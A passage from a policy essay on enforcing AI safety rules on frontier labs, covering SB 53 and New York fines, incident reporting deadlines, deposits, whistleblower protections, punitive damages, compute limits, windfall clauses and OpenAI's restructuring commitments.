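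Both states considered fines of that size and then reduced them. The California Assembly's analysis of SB 53 records that legislators lowered the maximum from $10 million. New York's original bill allowed $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York’s AI safety and transparency bill*. California also narrowed some categories of reportable incident to cases of actual harm, so the state may not hear about near misses, which could have given it the earliest warning.

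New York's 72-hour reporting deadline starts when a lab determines that a critical incident has occurred (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*), so a lab that is slow to recognise an incident gains time, even if the delay is unintentional. According to Not For Private Gain, on 27 June, more than three weeks before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, its staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, wants governments to have the power to investigate serious incidents as well as receive reports of them.

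California must begin publishing annual anonymised summaries of incidents by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. If a summary contains far fewer incidents than the labs have admitted elsewhere, either the definition of an incident is too narrow or labs are not reporting.

Another weakness of SB 53 is that each lab writes the safety framework it can be penalised for breaking, so a lab can reduce its legal risk by promising less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework meant to satisfy SB 53 and the European rules. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the company's Preparedness Framework. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to stop developing a model that reaches certain critical capabilities and to work with outside testers. The new framework leaves out the first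 promise and says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input. The Preparedness Framework's promises remain, but they are voluntary, and California can fine OpenAI only for breaking the new framework.

### Deposits

A government could also make each lab deposit money that it would forfeit if it broke the rules. Since 1977, American coal companies have had to post bonds before mining, so that money is available to restore the land. Some states let large companies guarantee the restoration with only their own finances, and the weakness of this became clear when several of the biggest went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016.

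Even if a lab has to pay in advance, its later conduct affects only whether it gets the money back, and it will discount a late refund just as it discounts a late fine. Suppose the lab with the three-year forecast deposits $1 billion without interest. If the refund comes after four years, it is worth about $270 million to the lab. If the lab gets the money back after three months of good conduct and then has to deposit it again, each refund is worth about $920 million.

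For a deposit to work, officials must therefore decide quickly whether the lab has complied, just as rivals are more likely to keep a promise to each other when compliance is checked monthly rather than yearly. But officials who must decide within three months may make mistakes, or may avoid taking $1 billion from a lab on disputed evidence. If every lab always gets its deposit back, even in quarters with serious incidents, the deposits have become a formality.

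### Employees as a fast channel

Employees can see that a test was skipped the same day. If they can report it safely, concealing it becomes riskier. In the reporting example, raising the chance of discovery from 50 to 90 per cent made a $10 million fine large enough to deter.

SB 53 protects lab employees who work on the risk of critical incidents. According to the law firm ZwillGen, labs may not stop these employees from disclosing information when they have reasonable cause to believe that the lab's activities endanger public health or safety, or that the lab has broken the law. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over them or over the problem. The law does not list journalists or private research groups as recipients.

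This gap matters because outside evaluators now do much of the checking. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found they had broken its policies on sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

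The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the research group that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. A lab has good reason to withhold some information even from friendly evaluators, since details of how an unreleased model breaks into computers could help criminals. But the dismissals may make other employees more cautious even if OpenAI acted properly, because they can see the penalty but not the evidence. A safer arrangement would include a written agreement, made before an evaluation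 begins, on what staff may tell the evaluator, and someone outside the company whom both sides can ask when they are unsure.

It will be hard to tell from the number of reports whether this channel works. California's attorney general must start publishing annual summaries of whistleblower reports by January 2027, but a low number could mean either that labs behave well or that staff are afraid to report. Resignations after unreported incidents would suggest fear.

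### Penalties larger than a lab can pay

Compulsory insurance could make a lab take account of a catastrophe it could not pay for, if the insurer inspected labs and charged careless ones more. The nuclear industry offers a precedent for insurers acting as inspectors. Kierans and colleagues cite Decker and Rauhut's finding that insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly judge nuclear operators by how well they manage risk, not only by whether they meet the legal minimum. Kierans and colleagues also note that operators who fail to take adequate security measures remain liable for harm caused by third parties. A similar rule for AI would make a lab liable for harm done by thieves who stole a poorly guarded model.

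However, insurers base their prices on past losses, and there has not yet been an AI catastrophe. They may refuse cover, exclude the worst outcomes or charge every lab the same. If careful and careless labs pay equal premiums, the insurance compensates victims but doesn't encourage testing.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes harm that could easily have been far worse. Labs would then pay for the risk of uninsurable disasters while they still had the money.

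Suppose a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, almost none of which the lab could pay for. The expected harm is $100 million. The same release has a 10 per cent chance of a warning accident that causes $10 million of damage. To make the lab's expected payments cover the missing $100 million, a court would have to charge it an extra $1 billion whenever the warning accident occurred, because 10 per cent of $1 billion is $100 million.

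Suppose testing costs $25 million and halves both risks. If the lab owes only compensation, it has little reason to test, because testing saves it only about $500,000 in expected payments for the smaller accident. With the punitive damages, testing saves it about $50 million. The method works only if the precautions that prevent the smaller accident also make the larger one less likely, and Weil would take this into account when setting the damages.

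Slow judgments would undermine the proposal. If judgment took four years and κ were 0, a lab with a 20-year forecast would treat the $50 million as $29 million and still test, but a lab with a three-year forecast would treat it as only $13 million and would not test. Insurance can't easily solve this problem, because California and New York bar companies from insuring against punitive damages.

The proposal would also require courts to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards much above nine times the compensation would be constitutional, but the award in the example is a hundred times the compensation. Worst of all, a disaster might come without any warning accident, so nobody would have charged the lab for the risk beforehand.

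Several bills would make it easier to sue labs, though none goes as far as Weil proposes. The AI LEAD Act, which two senators introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue under federal law (Faegre Drinker, 2025). A proposal from Representative Lori Trahan would help third parties sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). New York's RAISE Act, by contrast, gives injured people no new right to sue, so they must rely on ordinary law. Easier lawsuits make a penalty more likely, but the penalty comes sooner only if the courts also speed up.

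Courts can already use voluntary safety standards to decide whether a lab was negligent. In a 1932 case that Kierans and colleagues describe, an American court found a tugboat's owner at fault for not carrying a working radio, although few tugboats carried one. A radio was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. By the same reasoning, a lab that skips an inexpensive and well-known test could be negligent even if all its rivals skip it.

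### When the prize outweighs the penalty

A larger fine may not deter a lab that expects an enormous prize. If the lab values a lead at $50 billion and has a 50 per cent chance of losing in court, the judgment would have to exceed $100 billion to deter it, and few companies could pay that.

Limits that apply to every lab instead reduce what a lab gains by breaking them. In the earlier example, a lab skipped its tests because a three-month lead was worth $600 million and the expected penalty was $500 million. If its rivals also have to wait three months, skipping the tests no longer gives it the same lead. The lab might still gain $100 million by selling its product earlier, but that is less than the expected penalty.

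The SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, limit how fast labs increase their models' capabilities or the resources used to develop them. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. Another bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track how AI systems develop their successors, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, but it would not restrict that work. Many lab employees have asked for the means to slow down together, so limits like those in the SAFE AI Act may have more support inside labs than a larger fine would.

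Koonin's main objection is that American limits don't bind foreign developers. He argues that countries keep agreements only while complying requires little sacrifice, and that slowing Western labs alone would give unaccountable governments the lead. He also thinks outsiders could not detect violations, because training a model on rented computers looks much like running a weather forecast.

But his example is a model with 70 billion parameters. The most capable models need much larger data centres, which few companies can build and none can easily hide. Inspectors could check compliance with limits on those sites more easily than with a ban on all powerful AI. This advantage would shrink as better methods let smaller data centres do the same work, so CAISI would have to revise the limits often. Signs of failure would include computing that labs cannot account for, development moving abroad,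 and unregulated rivals catching up faster than before.

### Obligations meant to outlast the change

Another approach is to raise κ, so that a penalty or duty keeps its force after transformative AI arrives. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues proposed a contract of this kind in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). A company promises to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous compared with the world economy. If it promised 20 per cent of profits above 1 per cent of world output (roughly $1.2 trillion a year), it would owe nothing today but $360 billion in a year when its profits reached $3 trillion.

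Companies might sign because the promise costs them almost nothing unless they become more successful than any existing firm, and it may win them goodwill now. The clause is meant to share wealth, not punish misconduct, but legislators could design penalties on the same principle. If a lab worth $1 trillion grew tenfold in value, a penalty of 0.1 per cent of its shares would rise from $1 billion to $10 billion, while a fixed fine would stay the same. The European Union's fines already grow with a company's sales.

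The obligation is difficult to keep in place until it matters. OpenAI once capped its investors' profits so that any extraordinary gains would go to its nonprofit, but it removed the cap in an ordinary corporate restructuring in October 2025, before transformative AI had produced the gains the cap was meant to capture. Windfall clauses at other companies would fail in the same way if the companies changed them as their profits approached the threshold.

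Somebody outside the company therefore needs the power to object early. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure, they secured 20 concessions. On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit alone appoints the directors and can remove them. It must give the states 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or mission.

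In September 2026 Not For Private Gain compared OpenAI's conduct with the agreements. It judged the company compliant on several points, including the committee's power to halt releases, and potentially noncompliant on three:

- putting the mission first in safety decisions, because of the Hugging Face attack and other incidents;
- giving the nonprofit enough staff and resources, because nobody appears to work full-time on overseeing the company;
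- having a majority of independent directors, because many of them have business ties to OpenAI or its industry.

The verdicts rest on public information and come from opponents of the restructuring, so they are reasons to investigate, not proof of a breach. A deeper problem is that the two boards have almost the same members. Kolter was then the only director who served on the nonprofit's board alone, and OpenAI had until late October to appoint another.

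The agreements would be a good test of whether κ can stay high, because they apply now and OpenAI could not escape them unless the states allowed it. A stock-market listing could strain them, since investors may want directors who put profit first. If the listing documents weakened the nonprofit's voting rights or its committee's powers, outsiders would see the failure before transformative AI arrived.

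### The case against haste

Rules that suit a three-year timeline could do lasting damage if transformative AI takes twenty. If compulsory approval cost society $10 billion a year by delaying useful products, the total would be $30 billion after three years and $200 billion after twenty. Compulsory approval could also protect the largest labs from smaller competitors, which can less easily afford to comply. Clark, who expects powerful AI soon, listed compulsory testing among the actions he might regret for this kind of reason.

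Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that governments risk entrenching rules that don't work if they act too early, and leaving people unprotected if they wait. They favour laws like SB 53 because disclosure produces evidence for better rules later. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Koonin also supports compulsory transparency, but warns that documentation can turn into "compliance theater".

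LawAI suggests postponing some rules until AI can do most of the work of complying. In its example, a ban on exporting dangerous models would start one month after the commerce secretary found that an automated system could identify such models with an error rate of at most 1 per cent, for no more than $10,000 per model. The start would then depend on when the technology was ready, whereas a fixed date might be too early or too late.

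But an AI system may become dangerous before another can reliably recognise the danger and, as LawAI acknowledges, an official who opposed the rule could refuse to make the finding. The trigger suits rules whose main burden is paperwork, but not a waiting period before release, which delays a lab by the same amount however cheap the paperwork becomes.

LawAI also argues that governments need years to build the capacity to oversee transformative AI, so they should start building institutions and sources of information now while avoiding heavy restrictions. Reporting duties, protection for employees and fines that rise with a company's size would be useful whenever transformative AI arrives. Approval requirements and limits on development do more harm if the forecasts are wrong, so Congress could make them expire after three years unless it renewed them. Labs would then know when to lobby against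 renewal, and even those that expect transformative AI soon would have reason to spend heavily before that date.
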